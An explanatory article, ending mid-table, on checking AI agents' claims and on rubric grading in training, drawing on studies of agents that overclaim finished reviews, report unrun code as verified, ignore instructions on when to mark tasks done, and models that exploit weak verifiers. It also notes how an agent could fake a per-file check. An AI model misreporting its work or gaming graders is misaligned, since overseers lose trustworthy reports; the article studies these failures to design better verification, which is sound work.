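These rates shouldn't be applied to agent work in general. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and scattered the evidence, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the scenarios mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its maker.

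### One clause per file

"Review every file" normally gets a single verdict, which the agent supplied in these runs. A verifier could replace that instruction with one clause per file. The payments service would need 221 clauses, including "the agent has read `schemas/statement_line_schema.py`". A program would list the files in the folder and search the transcript for each file's contents.

For the run in which Claude Opus 5 claimed to have reviewed all 221 modules, this check would mark 175 clauses as met and 46 as unmet, and would list the 46 files. One of them, the statement schema, contained the only planted defect the agent missed. The team could send the agent back to those files instead of arguing about whether the review was complete.

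Smyth and colleagues already had a program that made this comparison, so nobody would have to write 221 sentences. They used the program to measure the agents, not to decide whether to accept the agents' work.

The clauses would probably help considerably. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the evidence for it had appeared in their context, but only 1.8% of the time when some or all of it had not. Some of the misses in the incomplete reviews must therefore come from unopened files, which the clauses would identify.

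But the clauses would catch little besides unopened files. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. The agents in the benchmark had no reason to aim at the "touched" measure, but an agent that knew it would be judged that way could print one line of each file with a single command and pass all 221 clauses. Requiring the agent to read every line would make this harder to fake, but an agent can read a file without reviewing it. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model only one defective proof, it sometimes certified the proof after restating the faulty step in its correct form, apparently without noticing the change.

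### Dividing the work

Smyth and colleagues also tested dividing up the work, though not per-file clauses. Some coding agents can hand parts of a job to subagents, which are copies of a model that work separately and report back. In a second experiment, six models attempted the same five scenarios, with 600 runs instructed to use subagents and 600 instructed not to.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
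|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Explicit overclaims, share of all runs | 34.5% | 16.3% |
| Misleading reports, share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

With delegation, the agents completed more of the work and so found more defects, but the remaining incomplete reviews were no more honest. Based on the percentages, the number of misleading reports fell from about 276 to 183, while the number that admitted the work was incomplete fell from about 66 to 12. A team using subagents would get fewer incomplete reviews, but the agent would be less likely to disclose that a review was incomplete.

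One possible reason is that the main agent's only information comes from its subagents. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for Claude Opus 5 that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. The experiment doesn't establish whether this caused the result.

### Why the agent should not tick its own list

Giving the agent the list of files to tick off as it goes would not make the clauses independently verifiable, because each tick is another claim by the agent. It would be simple to set up, though, and could help an agent that loses its place.

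Many of the false claims in OverclaimBench were already quite specific. Grok-4.6 reported that it had read all 210 packets in the backlog and correctly gave their total as 519 files, although it had opened only 106. An agent can get that total from a directory listing, and it could use the same listing to tick off all 519 files without opening them. Requiring every box to be ticked before the agent can stop would therefore help little if the agent ticks the boxes itself.

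Agents also do not reliably follow rules about when to mark a task as done. In some of the conversations that Tang and colleagues analysed, developers told agents to mark tasks as done only after explicit approval, and the agents ignored the instruction even after repeated objections.

A self-ticked list makes a false report easier to expose if somebody checks it. A claim of "full coverage" is awkward to check by hand, but a reviewer can quickly compare a tick next to a named file with the transcript. Suppose an agent ticked all 221 modules but left 46 unopened. A reviewer who checked ten random ticks against the transcript would have about a 91% chance of catching at least one unopened file, or about 69% with five ticks. If the agent had left only one file unopened, a spot check would probably miss it, and the reviewer would need the program.

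### Reports that admit partial work

Agents do sometimes disclose precisely what they left out. In one of the proof reviews, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, listed how many it had read in each folder, and identified the 113 unread proofs in one folder as the main gap. This account matched the transcript.

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 25 tasks that involved building, extending or improving an agent, then audited the final reports from the building and improving tasks. They compared each report with the agent's actions, the files it delivered and the feedback it had received. A report counted as unsupported only if these records contradicted it, so a good-faith report of success did not count as unsupported just because the agent then failed the hidden tests.

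| Final report | Reports | Contradicted by the record |
|---|---|---|
| Asserted completion | 40 | 9 |
| Admitted partial work or failure | 21 | 0 |

All nine unsupported reports claimed that the work was complete. In four of them, the agent claimed that the code worked, or that it had verified the code, when the final version or the relevant part of it had never run. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its program produced the required output for both practice cases, but it had never run the version it delivered. In another case, Qwen3.6 described a research agent as complete and validated, with all its citations in order. In the previous round's feedback, the research agent had scored 5 points out of 100 on both practice cases, with no matching citations.

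None of the admissions of failure was found to be false, which is encouraging, but there were only 21 of them. If one in ten such admissions were false, a sample of 21 would still contain no false ones about one time in nine. An agent that reports failure also usually claims less, so its report contains fewer claims that the record could show to be false.

The other 31 claims of completion were not necessarily correct. Wang and colleagues found that the delivered agents in the building tasks scored an average of 11.2 out of 100 on the hidden cases, and 20 of the 50 runs scored zero. An agent's records can be consistent with its claim because the agent never tried the cases in which its work fails, as happened with the missing index in the database migration.

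The agents extended in the remaining tasks also reported outcomes that their own logs or stored data contradicted, in 13 of the 33 runs that delivered something. One delivery for OpenWiki, a documentation agent, had to fill five categories of output. It left four empty in every hidden case, but passed all the validity checks and declared its run complete. Checking a separate clause for each category would have produced four failures.

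A team that receives such a report can reasonably mark whatever the agent admits to leaving out as unmet and send it back without first gathering evidence. If the work was already done, the team loses a little time. The team needs to check each clause that the agent claims to have completed. It also needs to check any clause the report doesn't mention, since agents didn't mention the gap in more than a quarter of the incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench.

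## Graders that accept one half of a compound criterion

Teams that check every clause an agent claims to have completed often use a model judge, which can repeat the agent's mistake. The judge may find good evidence that the customer records moved and then also pass the rollback without evidence for it.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) measured how often graders give credit that a criterion doesn't support, and how that frequency changes when a model trains on the grader's scores. The tasks were medical and scientific questions, not agent jobs, but the graders used rubrics in the usual way.

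### A weak grader and a strong one

The researchers, at the data company Scale AI, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model. Every prompt had its own rubric. A training verifier marked each criterion met or unmet, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The researchers did four main training runs, two in each subject. In each pair, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, which is stronger and costs much more to run.

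Three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses against the same rubrics to determine which credits the model had earned. This reference panel did not influence training. The researchers first compared each verifier's verdicts with the panel's majority verdicts on responses from the untrained model. They counted a false accept when the verifier passed a criterion that the panel failed.

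| Verifier | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science | False accepts, medicine | False accepts, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% |

A developer with a limited budget might well settle for the cheap verifier in medicine, where about one verdict in ten is a false accept.

### The exploitation rate

Every 25 training steps, the researchers graded the model's responses to a fixed set of 300 test prompts in each subject. They called a criterion newly credited if the training verifier marked it met at a checkpoint and unmet at the previous one. A new credit counted as wrong if all three panel models marked the criterion unmet. The exploitation rate is the total weight of the wrong new credits divided by the total weight of all new credits.

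Suppose that a rubric about pregnancy has four criteria, and the training verifier now marks all of them met:

| Criterion | Weight | Verifier at the previous checkpoint | Panel now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises seeing a doctor | 5 | Met | All three accept |
| States that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass, leading to hemodilution (thinner blood) | 4 | Unmet | All three reject |
| Lists at least three symptoms of anaemia | 3 | Unmet | Two reject, one accepts |
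| Uses language a layperson can follow | 3 | Unmet | All three accept |

The first criterion is excluded because its credit isn't new. The other three have a combined weight of 10. One panel model accepted the third, so only the second counts as wrong, and the exploitation rate is 4 out of 10, or 40%. The real calculation pools the criteria for all the test prompts.

| Subject | Training verifier | Exploitation rate during training |
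|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of training with the weak verifier, the panel rejected most of the model's apparent gains. The reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Two larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same climb of about 25 points in medicine, so the problem wasn't limited to a small model.

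The 65% is far above the 10.3% in the first table, partly because the exploitation rate counts only newly awarded credits. A verifier will sometimes mark a borderline criterion unmet at one checkpoint and met at the next, although the response has hardly changed. This may be why the rate was already 39% at the first measurement. The rate would also rise if the model ran out of genuine improvements to make. Either way, a verifier's error rate on ordinary responses was a poor guide to how well it would work as a training signal.

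The panel can also be wrong. When the researchers compared its unanimous rejections with the verdicts of medical and scientific experts on another set of responses, the panel scored about 80 out of 100 on a measure that weighs passes and fails equally. They regard the exploitation rates as lower bounds because a credit counts as wrong only if every panel model rejects it. The rates are lower bounds only if these unanimous rejections are mostly right. Results on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics, give some independent support. The model trained with the weak verifier peaked there at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong verifier kept nearly all of its gain.

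### What the wrong credits had in common

The four runs produced 53,447 wrong credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the graders' explanations and wrote a sentence explaining why the verifier had failed. A smaller model then sorted the sentences into six types in three groups.

| Group | Type | Share | What the verifier accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial compound (36.0%) | Missing conjunct | 32.9% | A, when the criterion required A and B |
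| | Incomplete enumeration | 3.1% | Fewer items than the criterion required |
| Implicit as explicit (34.6%) | Inferred content | 17.9% | A claim the response never made but the context suggested |
| | Missing supporting element | 16.6% | The main claim without the required reason, contrast or qualifier |
| Imprecise verification (29.4%) | Topical alignment | 21.1% | A response on the right topic that lacked the specific claim |
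| | Concept substitution | 8.3% | A related but different concept |

The missing conjunct is the most common type of error by a clear margin. In one case, GPT-5.4 wrote that the verifier had "accepted partial satisfaction of a multi-part requirement as full credit". A grader could make the same mistake on the second criterion in the pregnancy example by accepting a response that explains how pregnancy thins the blood but never makes the required comparison between plasma and red cells.

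GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types barely changed with the verifier's strength, the subject or the stage of training. A stronger verifier should therefore reduce all types of error by roughly the same proportion, including credit for partly met compound criteria.

Incomplete enumerations account for only 3.1% of the wrong credits, although criteria that ask for a list of items, such as three symptoms, carried 17.9% of the weight in a sample of the rubrics. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a stated number may be easier for a verifier to enforce than an "and". If so, that is a reason to write "all 221 modules" where the number is known.

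### How much of this is due to bundling

Compound criteria accounted for 36% of the wrong credits, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't split them and measure again, so their study can't establish that splitting would prevent about a third of wrong credits. The study also doesn't give the number of compound criteria in the rubrics, so it can't show whether graders wrongly credit them more often than other criteria. If a tenth of all criteria were compound, a 36% share would mean that graders wrongly credited them far more often than the rest, but if half were, it would mean a slightly lower rate than average.

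The true share could also be larger than 36%. A criterion that asks for a recommendation and the reason for it contains two conditions, but the taxonomy classifies a missing reason as "implicit as explicit". Counting missing supporting elements as well brings the share that splitting might address to 52.6%.

At the end of the medical run with the weak verifier, 65 of every 100 points of new credit were wrong. By a rough calculation, if splitting had removed the partial compounds and changed nothing else, 41.6 of the remaining 76.6 points would have been wrong, or 54%. Removing the missing supporting elements as well would have lowered the rate to 47%. These estimates assume that the pooled shares apply to this run and to weights as well as counts. The stronger verifier kept the rate at or below 21% with the same compound criteria, so splitting seems better suited to supplementing a good verifier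 than to replacing one.

The prompt given to all the graders included this instruction for criteria with several parts: "Only return true if all of the criteria are met." The instruction did not stop the weak verifier from accepting one half of a criterion as enough.

The same prompt makes an exception for criteria that contain "such as", "for example" or "including", which a response can meet without covering everything listed. This is sensible for examples, but "including" can also introduce a requirement. If the criterion is "migrate the customer records, including a working rollback", a grader could follow its instructions exactly and pass a migration that has no rollback.

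### The rule against compound criteria

Benchmark and rubric designers were already avoiding compound criteria before this study. *INFOBENCH* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) broke 500 instructions into 2,250 yes/no questions. One instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews from ten customers, half of them positive, followed by a two-sentence summary. It became eight questions. One is whether each review is just one sentence long, and a single longer review makes the answer "no". An expert wrote each set of questions, and a second expert reviewed it until both agreed that the questions were atomic.

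Even so, one of the eight asks whether the text contains exactly ten reviews from ten different customers. Ten reviews from nine customers would meet half of that.

Qin and colleagues had three experts rate models' responses with yes/no questions and with an overall score from 1 to 5. The experts agreed with each other more on the questions. This supports using a list of questions in place of a general impression. It is weaker evidence for splitting compound criteria, since the experts never graded the same condition both as one compound question and as separate questions. They also always gave the overall score first, so they already knew the responses when they reached the questions.

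By 2025 the rule had appeared in prompts that tell language models how to write rubrics. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 a list of tips, including one headed "Atomicity / Non-stacked". Its bad example is a single criterion requiring a response to identify George Washington as the first US president and mention that he served two terms. The good version has a separate criterion for each fact. According to the tip, most criteria containing "and" can be split this way.

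In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) list "non-atomic" as one of nine ways a rubric can fail. The term applies when a single scored item bundles requirements that a grader could score independently, with no rule for partial credit. They give the example of ten points for a summary that is "clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise, and engaging". They accept a bundled item if its parts have separate scores.

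They also damaged good rubrics on purpose to see which measures of rubric quality would change. In one test, they merged pairs of criteria in 60 expert-written rubrics. The merged criteria scored higher on relevance to the task because each covered more of it, and average relevance rose as they merged more criteria. A team that has a model write its rubrics and picks the ones with the most relevant criteria could therefore end up with compound criteria without asking for them.

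### Splitting a criterion and grading again

Aich and colleagues scored the rubrics, not the graders' verdicts, so their experiment doesn't show whether a grader makes more mistakes on a merged criterion. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) uses a design that could show this. It takes a medical benchmark criterion that lists several independent conditions, replaces it with one criterion per condition, and has the responses regraded. A six-point criterion with three conditions becomes three criteria worth two points each. The rest of the rubric stays the same, so any change in the grading comes from the structure of that one criterion.

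A change in the score doesn't necessarily mean that the grader was wrong, though. Take a response that meets two of the three conditions:

| Grader | Score on the compound criterion | Score after splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Strict and accurate | 0 | 4 |
| Accepts partial satisfaction | 6 | 4 |

The strict grader made no mistake either time, but the score still rose by four points because the split criteria give partial credit. Finding wrongly awarded credit requires comparing verdicts. If the grader passed the compound criterion and then failed one of its parts, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong. Any team can use this check to find suspicious cases in its own rubrics without human labels.

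Splitting can also make graders more consistent without making them more accurate. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), an editor model divided rubrics from three datasets into 75 atomic sub-criteria, then reworded those on which a panel of model judges disagreed. The judges then agreed more with each other, but their agreement with people didn't increase. Because the procedure also involved rewording, the result can't be attributed to splitting alone. It is still a reason not to treat agreement among models as evidence that a split has worked, since they may all overlook the same missing half.

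*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its method splits any criterion that more than two of eight sample responses satisfy, on the grounds that it is too broad to tell good responses from better ones. The judge, GPT-4o, had to pick the better of two responses.

| Rubric | Correct choices on the benchmark JudgeBench |
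|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% |
| Written with sample responses to hand | 66.8% |
| Split repeatedly and filtered, equal weights | 70.0% |
| Split repeatedly and filtered, weights adjusted for overlap | 73.3% |

The step from 66.8% to 70.0% is the closest thing to a test of splitting. It amounts to about eleven of the 350 response pairs, and the method also filtered out misleading and redundant criteria, so splitting may account for only part of the gain. In the second row, a list of poorly chosen criteria made the judge worse than it was with no list.

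None of this tests the inference from Mahmoud and colleagues, which is about training. Testing it would take two training runs with the same verifier, one on the original rubrics and one on those rubrics with the compound criteria split, and a panel to count the wrong credits in each. Aich and colleagues describe a similar comparison, between models trained on clean and damaged rubrics, as the most immediate next experiment to follow from their results.

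### Judging criteria together or apart

Splitting a compound criterion is different from judging each criterion in its own prompt. A grader can receive ten atomic criteria in one prompt and return ten verdicts, or it can receive ten prompts with one criterion each. The number of prompts seems to matter little, and researchers have tested its effect more directly than the effect of splitting.

The graders in the Scale AI study received the whole rubric at once. When the researchers repeated the comparison with medical experts and gave the graders one criterion at a time, agreement shifted by less than 1.5 percentage points. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar result for three models that graded chemistry answers. Accuracy with the whole rubric differed from accuracy with single criteria by −0.9, +0.7 and +2.2 points, and all three differences could be due to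 chance.

An agent's work is harder to grade than a written answer because the evidence may be anywhere in a long transcript or in the files the agent left behind. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) presents SAURON, a verifier that investigates related criteria together but gives each its own verdict. In the paper's running example, a user asks a personal assistant to track February's spending and update a savings report, and the agent replies that it has done so. One criterion requires the Amazon total in the report to match the account data, and another requires the agent to have consulted the account before reporting the total. SAURON looks up the account data once and uses it for both. The agent meets the second criterion because it consulted the account, but it fails the first because it reported $1,147 instead of $1,832.48.

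When the researchers gave each criterion its own investigation, accuracy fell by 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale, the cost rose by 63%, and the verifier needed about two and a half times as many steps. Clauses can therefore share an investigation and still be independently verifiable. For the migration, one trial run on a test database could provide the evidence for all three clauses.

These comparisons left the criteria as they were, so they don't show whether a grader should receive compound criteria.

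### Half-met criteria divide the graders

Model judges are sometimes more generous than humans and sometimes stricter. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a benchmark of the values that agents act on, three psychologists and a model judge scored 1,080 rubric items from 0 to 2. The humans and the model gave the same score 91.8% of the time, and when they disagreed, the humans most often gave a 1 and the model a 2. But in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), the model judges were stricter than the human experts. The paper's explanation is that the two probably interpreted partial fulfilment differently.

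SAURON was stricter than people as well. It disagreed with human annotators on 65 of 2,586 criteria, and in 34 of these it marked the criterion unmet because of its literal wording or a single subclause, while the annotators considered it met overall. On a strict reading, SAURON was right at least where a subclause had failed. The annotators presumably thought the missing part didn't matter much, and they may have been right too, but a single verdict on a compound criterion can't record both judgments.

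Letting graders mark half-met criteria as "partial" seems to make grading less consistent. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for agents that write research reports, found that agreement between models and people was about 20 points higher with a plain yes or no than with a scale that included "partial". Some of that gain comes from having two options instead of three, which leaves graders fewer ways to disagree. A "partial" verdict also doesn't show which part is missing, the most useful fact for a team that has to send the work back. Two atomic criteria with yes/no verdicts would show this.

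### Atomic criteria can leak too

The other two groups in the taxonomy, inferred content and imprecise verification, can occur even when a criterion isn't compound. For example, "Mentions that George Washington served two terms" is as atomic as a criterion can reasonably be. If a response says only that Washington declined to run again in 1796, a grader could infer the two terms from background knowledge and give the credit, although the response never mentions them. Another response might discuss the two-term tradition among American presidents without saying how long Washington served, and a grader that matches on topic could pass that as well. Together, these two groups account for 47.3% of the wrong credits.

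A model judge that only reads the code could wrongly credit the migration's rollback clause in the same two ways. It might see a plausible reverse step and infer that the rollback works, or it might accept a passing test that has "rollback" in its name but checks only whether the command finishes.

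## Separate criteria added into one score

A verifier that makes no mistakes passes the migration attempt on the schema and records clauses, and fails it on the rollback clause because the reverse step is empty. Training needs a single number, so the three verdicts have to be combined. If each clause is worth one point, the attempt earns two out of three. A strict verifier would have given it zero on the original single-sentence requirement.

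Splitting the requirement therefore shows that the rollback is missing, but when developers add the verdicts into one score, an agent that leaves the rollback out also scores higher than before. An agent that managed a working rollback one time in three would lose, on average, only a ninth of the maximum score by never attempting one.

### Two ways to combine the verdicts

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studies what this does to a model in training. It gives the usual additive score as a weighted sum:

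score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) / (sum of the positive weights)

Each of the m criteria has a weight wᵢ and a value sᵢ, which is 1 if the judge marks the criterion met and 0 if not. A criterion that describes something to avoid has a negative weight. Any result below 0 is set to 0, and any above 1 is set to 1. Under this formula, a response can make up for a missed criterion by meeting others, which the paper calls compensation.

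The alternative is to sort the criteria into groups and give a group its points only if all its criteria hold:

group verdict g = q₁ × q₂ × … , over the criteria in that group

score = (W₁g₁ + W₂g₂ + … ) / (W₁ + W₂ + … )

Here qᵢ is 1 if the response complies with criterion i and 0 if it doesn't. For a criterion with a negative weight, complying means that the unwanted behaviour is absent. W is the sum of the absolute weights in a group. A single 0 makes the group's product 0, whatever the other criteria in the group score. The formula reduces to the weighted sum when each group has one criterion and no weights are negative, and to conjunctive acceptance when all the criteria are in one group.

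The two formulas also differ in how much the average score rises when the model becomes slightly more likely to meet criterion i. Under the weighted sum, the rise depends only on that criterion's share of the total weight. Under the grouped formula, if the model meets the criteria independently, the rise is proportional to the group's share of the total weight multiplied by the probability that the model meets every other criterion in the group.

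### Five criteria, one of them hard

In this example, five criteria have equal weight. The model meets each of the four easy ones with probability 0.95 and the hard one with probability 0.3. The middle column groups the hard criterion with one easy criterion and puts the other three easy criteria in a second group.

| | Summed | Two groups | All five must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
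| Gain from 0.1 more on the hard criterion | 0.020 | 0.038 | 0.081 |
| Gain from 0.1 more on an easy criterion | 0.020 | 0.012 or 0.054 | 0.026 |

The summed average is (4 × 0.95 + 0.3) / 5. If all five must hold, it is 0.95⁴ × 0.3. (An easy criterion can really rise by only 0.05 before it reaches certainty, so the last row is just for comparison.)

When developers sum the criteria, an improvement on the hard criterion raises the score as much as the same improvement on an easy one, which presumably takes less learning. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives the example of a correct decision about how urgent a case is, which can earn the same credit as a reminder to drink water. When all five criteria must hold, an improvement on the hard one raises the score about three times as much as the same improvement on an easy one.

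In the two-group column, each of the three easy criteria in the second group is worth 0.054, more than the hard one, because the other criteria in that group are nearly always met. Grouping therefore doesn't automatically direct the model towards the hard criterion, and its effect depends heavily on who draws up the groups.

Assuming independence is also a simplification, because the care taken over a response tends to affect several criteria at once. The average for all five could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.30, depending on how the criteria are correlated.

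### What happened to the medical models

The researchers trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on medical questions with roughly thirty criteria per question. They then used another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to score the trained models on HealthBench for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage uses criteria specific to each question, like those rewarded in training. Appropriateness uses criteria that physicians agreed on and that the researchers held out of training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. The table gives the results for the 4B model, averaged over three training runs for each reward.

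| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Full method (ProRubric) | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points but cut appropriateness by 28.1 points, more than half. Grouping the same criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of those points. In the full method, a language model also rewrites each group as a short description with a failure clause. This did better on both measures but left appropriateness 17.3 points below the untrained model. The researchers call this a trade-off, because the untrained model's cautious answers miss most of the question-specific criteria. The 8B model's appropriateness scores followed the same order, with 62.5 before training, 45.8 with the full method and 29.5 after training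 on the sum.

One user in the benchmark writes only "My baby has a fever." The model trained on the summed score replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion is that the referral not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care. The model trained with the full method replied with 5,277 characters and met both criteria.

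Even the full method adds up the groups, so a model has fewer ways to compensate for a failure but can still do so. For a question about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, the method turned 32 criteria into four groups. The group about recognising an emergency had a weight of 59 out of 233, so a response that failed it could still earn 75% of the points.

The researchers also tested the incentives before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how many points each edit gained or lost.

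| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Grouped word for word | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Paraphrasing an answer changed the scores by about one point, so changes of that size mean little. Under the weighted sum, naming an item raised the score substantially, while deleting the key recommendation barely lowered it.

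Grouping stopped awarding points for merely naming an item, but it hardly increased the points lost when the critical clause was deleted, probably because many of these groups had already failed. A failed group has no points left to lose, so deleting the clause doesn't lower the score. Conjunctive scoring therefore protects a critical clause only when the work meets the other criteria in its group.

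### Length, judges and weights

The models trained on the sum wrote answers about four times as long as the untrained model's. Halving the response limit made the answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness only from 26.0 to 27.1, so length seems to explain little of the low appropriateness score.

The choice of judge changed the size of the effect more than its direction. Appropriateness fell by 8.2 points instead of 28.1 when the judge came from the same family as the one used in training. A third judge, GPT-5.6-luna, gave much lower scores but ranked the models in nearly the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna compared medical answers without a rubric, they chose the untrained model's answer over that of the model trained on the sum in 66% and 94% of the pairs they could decide, respectively. They disagreed about whether the full method beat the untrained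 model. No clinicians scored the trained models' answers, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians' labels almost as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1).

Giving a critical criterion such as the rollback more points may not help. When the researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria and removed the weight from duplicates and formatting, appropriateness was 25.3, no better than before. Fixed weights may be too blunt, and *MetaRubric* (2026) instead adjusts them during training, moving weight from kinds of criteria the model has mastered to those it still misses. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) addresses a different problem, which is that a sum ignores dependencies among criteria. In the migration, a note explaining how to run the rollback could earn its points even though no rollback exists. The paper's method records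 such dependencies in a graph and adjusts each criterion's score accordingly.

The training questions didn't cause the problem either. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on good example answers, without a reward, appropriateness rose to 66.3, the highest of any 4B model in the study. However, this model did worse than the untrained one on two tests of medical and scientific knowledge.

These controls are good evidence that summing separately scored criteria caused much of the damage in medicine, but they don't show that a strict "all must hold" rule is the best replacement. Appropriateness was 36.3 when each group could earn partial credit on a four-level scale, and 36.7 when the judge read the whole checklist and returned one overall score. Both are within run-to-run variation of the full method's 36.8, and the researchers don't claim that the strict rule is better.

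Their grouped judge also returns one verdict per group, under an instruction that every item must hold. Graders often miss one part of a compound question like this. It would be safer to collect a verdict on each item and have a program combine them.

### Failure clauses

A failure clause names a condition under which a group earns no points, whatever else the response contains. Such clauses are useful because the rule that all criteria must hold covers only the criteria someone wrote. In the medical rubrics, no criterion forbade a needless high-risk test, so a model lost no points for recommending one until failure clauses were added. A negative weight could also discourage the recommendation, but the model could make up those points elsewhere, whereas it can't recover the points for a group that a failure clause has voided.

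Without these clauses, appropriateness was 34.5 instead of 36.8. It was lower in all three runs, by 0.9 to 4.0 points, so the clauses seem to help a little. The comparison probably understates their effect, because the researchers removed only sentences that matched explicit failure wording.

For the migration, a failure clause might award no points for the rollback group if the forward step deletes the old table before anyone has saved a copy. Even a well-written reverse step would then earn nothing, because it would have no data to restore.

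But a badly chosen failure clause lets a minor point fail a whole group. In the car accident example, the emergency group fails if the answer doesn't mention avoiding food and drink, which matters if the patient might need surgery. An answer that recommended going straight to hospital but omitted this advice would score as low for that group as one that recommended staying at home.

### Medicine was the worst case

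The researchers repeated the training in three other domains. In each, they scored responses to 200 prompts on four general criteria, such as whether the response addresses the main request first and avoids repetition. The table shows the change from the untrained model.

| Domain | Weighted sum | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
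| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Part of the explanation is how much a low-effort addition could raise the reward. In medicine, naming an item without analysing it raised the reward about a third as much as adding real substance. In science, where a criterion might ask for a full derivation, 195 of 300 such edits left the reward unchanged. Appropriateness still fell in science because the summed score also rewarded correct material that nobody had asked for. The researchers have no firm explanation for the improvement in writing. The rubrics also differ, averaging 7.5 criteria per question in science and around thirty in the other domains, so comparing four domains can't separate the effect of the task from that of the rubric.

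Users sometimes want breadth. On ResearchQA, a benchmark of questions about research literature, the model trained on the sum scored slightly higher than the one trained with the full method (62.9 versus 61.1) because it listed minor cases that the other model left out.

All of these tasks asked for written answers. In agent work, the closest equivalent to naming an item might be satisfying a criterion such as "the migration file contains a reverse step", which an empty step would meet. If so, adding the criteria into one score should do less harm when each criterion requires a result, such as restored tables, but nobody in this study tested that.

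Agent rewards can have the same flaw. *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation* (2026) describes a training run for an agent that operates iPhone apps. In each attempt at a task, the agent could collect up to 30 points for acceptable steps, plus 10 for completing the task. Finishing in eight steps earned at most 18 points, while wandering for 30 steps without finishing could earn up to 30. The researchers replaced this reward with one that gives negative points for wrong actions and unsuccessful endings.

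### The case for partial credit

Developers have a good reason to sum criteria anyway. Many train with GRPO, a method that samples several attempts at the same task and compares each attempt's reward with the average for the set. If every attempt gets the same reward, the comparison gives the model nothing to learn from. With an all-or-nothing reward, this happens whenever all the attempts succeed or all of them fail, even if some failed attempts came much closer than others. In *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), the share of attempts that contributed almost no signal grew from 14% to 48% during training.

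In the five-criterion example, 89% of sets of eight attempts would contain at least one complete success, which is enough for training. If the probability of meeting the hard criterion were 0.01 instead of 0.3, only about 6% of sets would contain one. The attempts' summed rewards would still differ within roughly four sets out of five, but nearly all of the differences would come from the easy criteria. Training could therefore continue on partial credit, but the model would learn little about meeting the hard criterion.

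Partial credit helps more when a task has many moderately difficult clauses. An agent that meets each of twenty clauses with probability 0.7 would meet them all in fewer than one in a thousand attempts. A summed reward lets it improve on each clause without first having to meet all twenty in a single attempt.

Some experiments support adding separate criteria into one score. In *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025), a reward of 0 or 1 for the outcome left most sets of attempts uninformative, while summed rubric criteria produced steady improvement. *Rubrics as Rewards* found that training on all criteria gave a better HealthBench score than training only on the essential ones (37.2% against 34.9%). When the medical study put each whole rubric into a single group, all attempts received the same reward in about two thirds of the sets. Coverage was 33.5, compared with 35.0 when the criteria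 were split into several groups, although appropriateness was no worse.

Other experiments favour the strict reward, mainly where the model already succeeds fairly often. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. A verifier judged each criterion separately, and a formula combined the verdicts. The scores are the percentage of responses that met every criterion.

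| Reward | Complex instructions | Instructions from earlier turns | System instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
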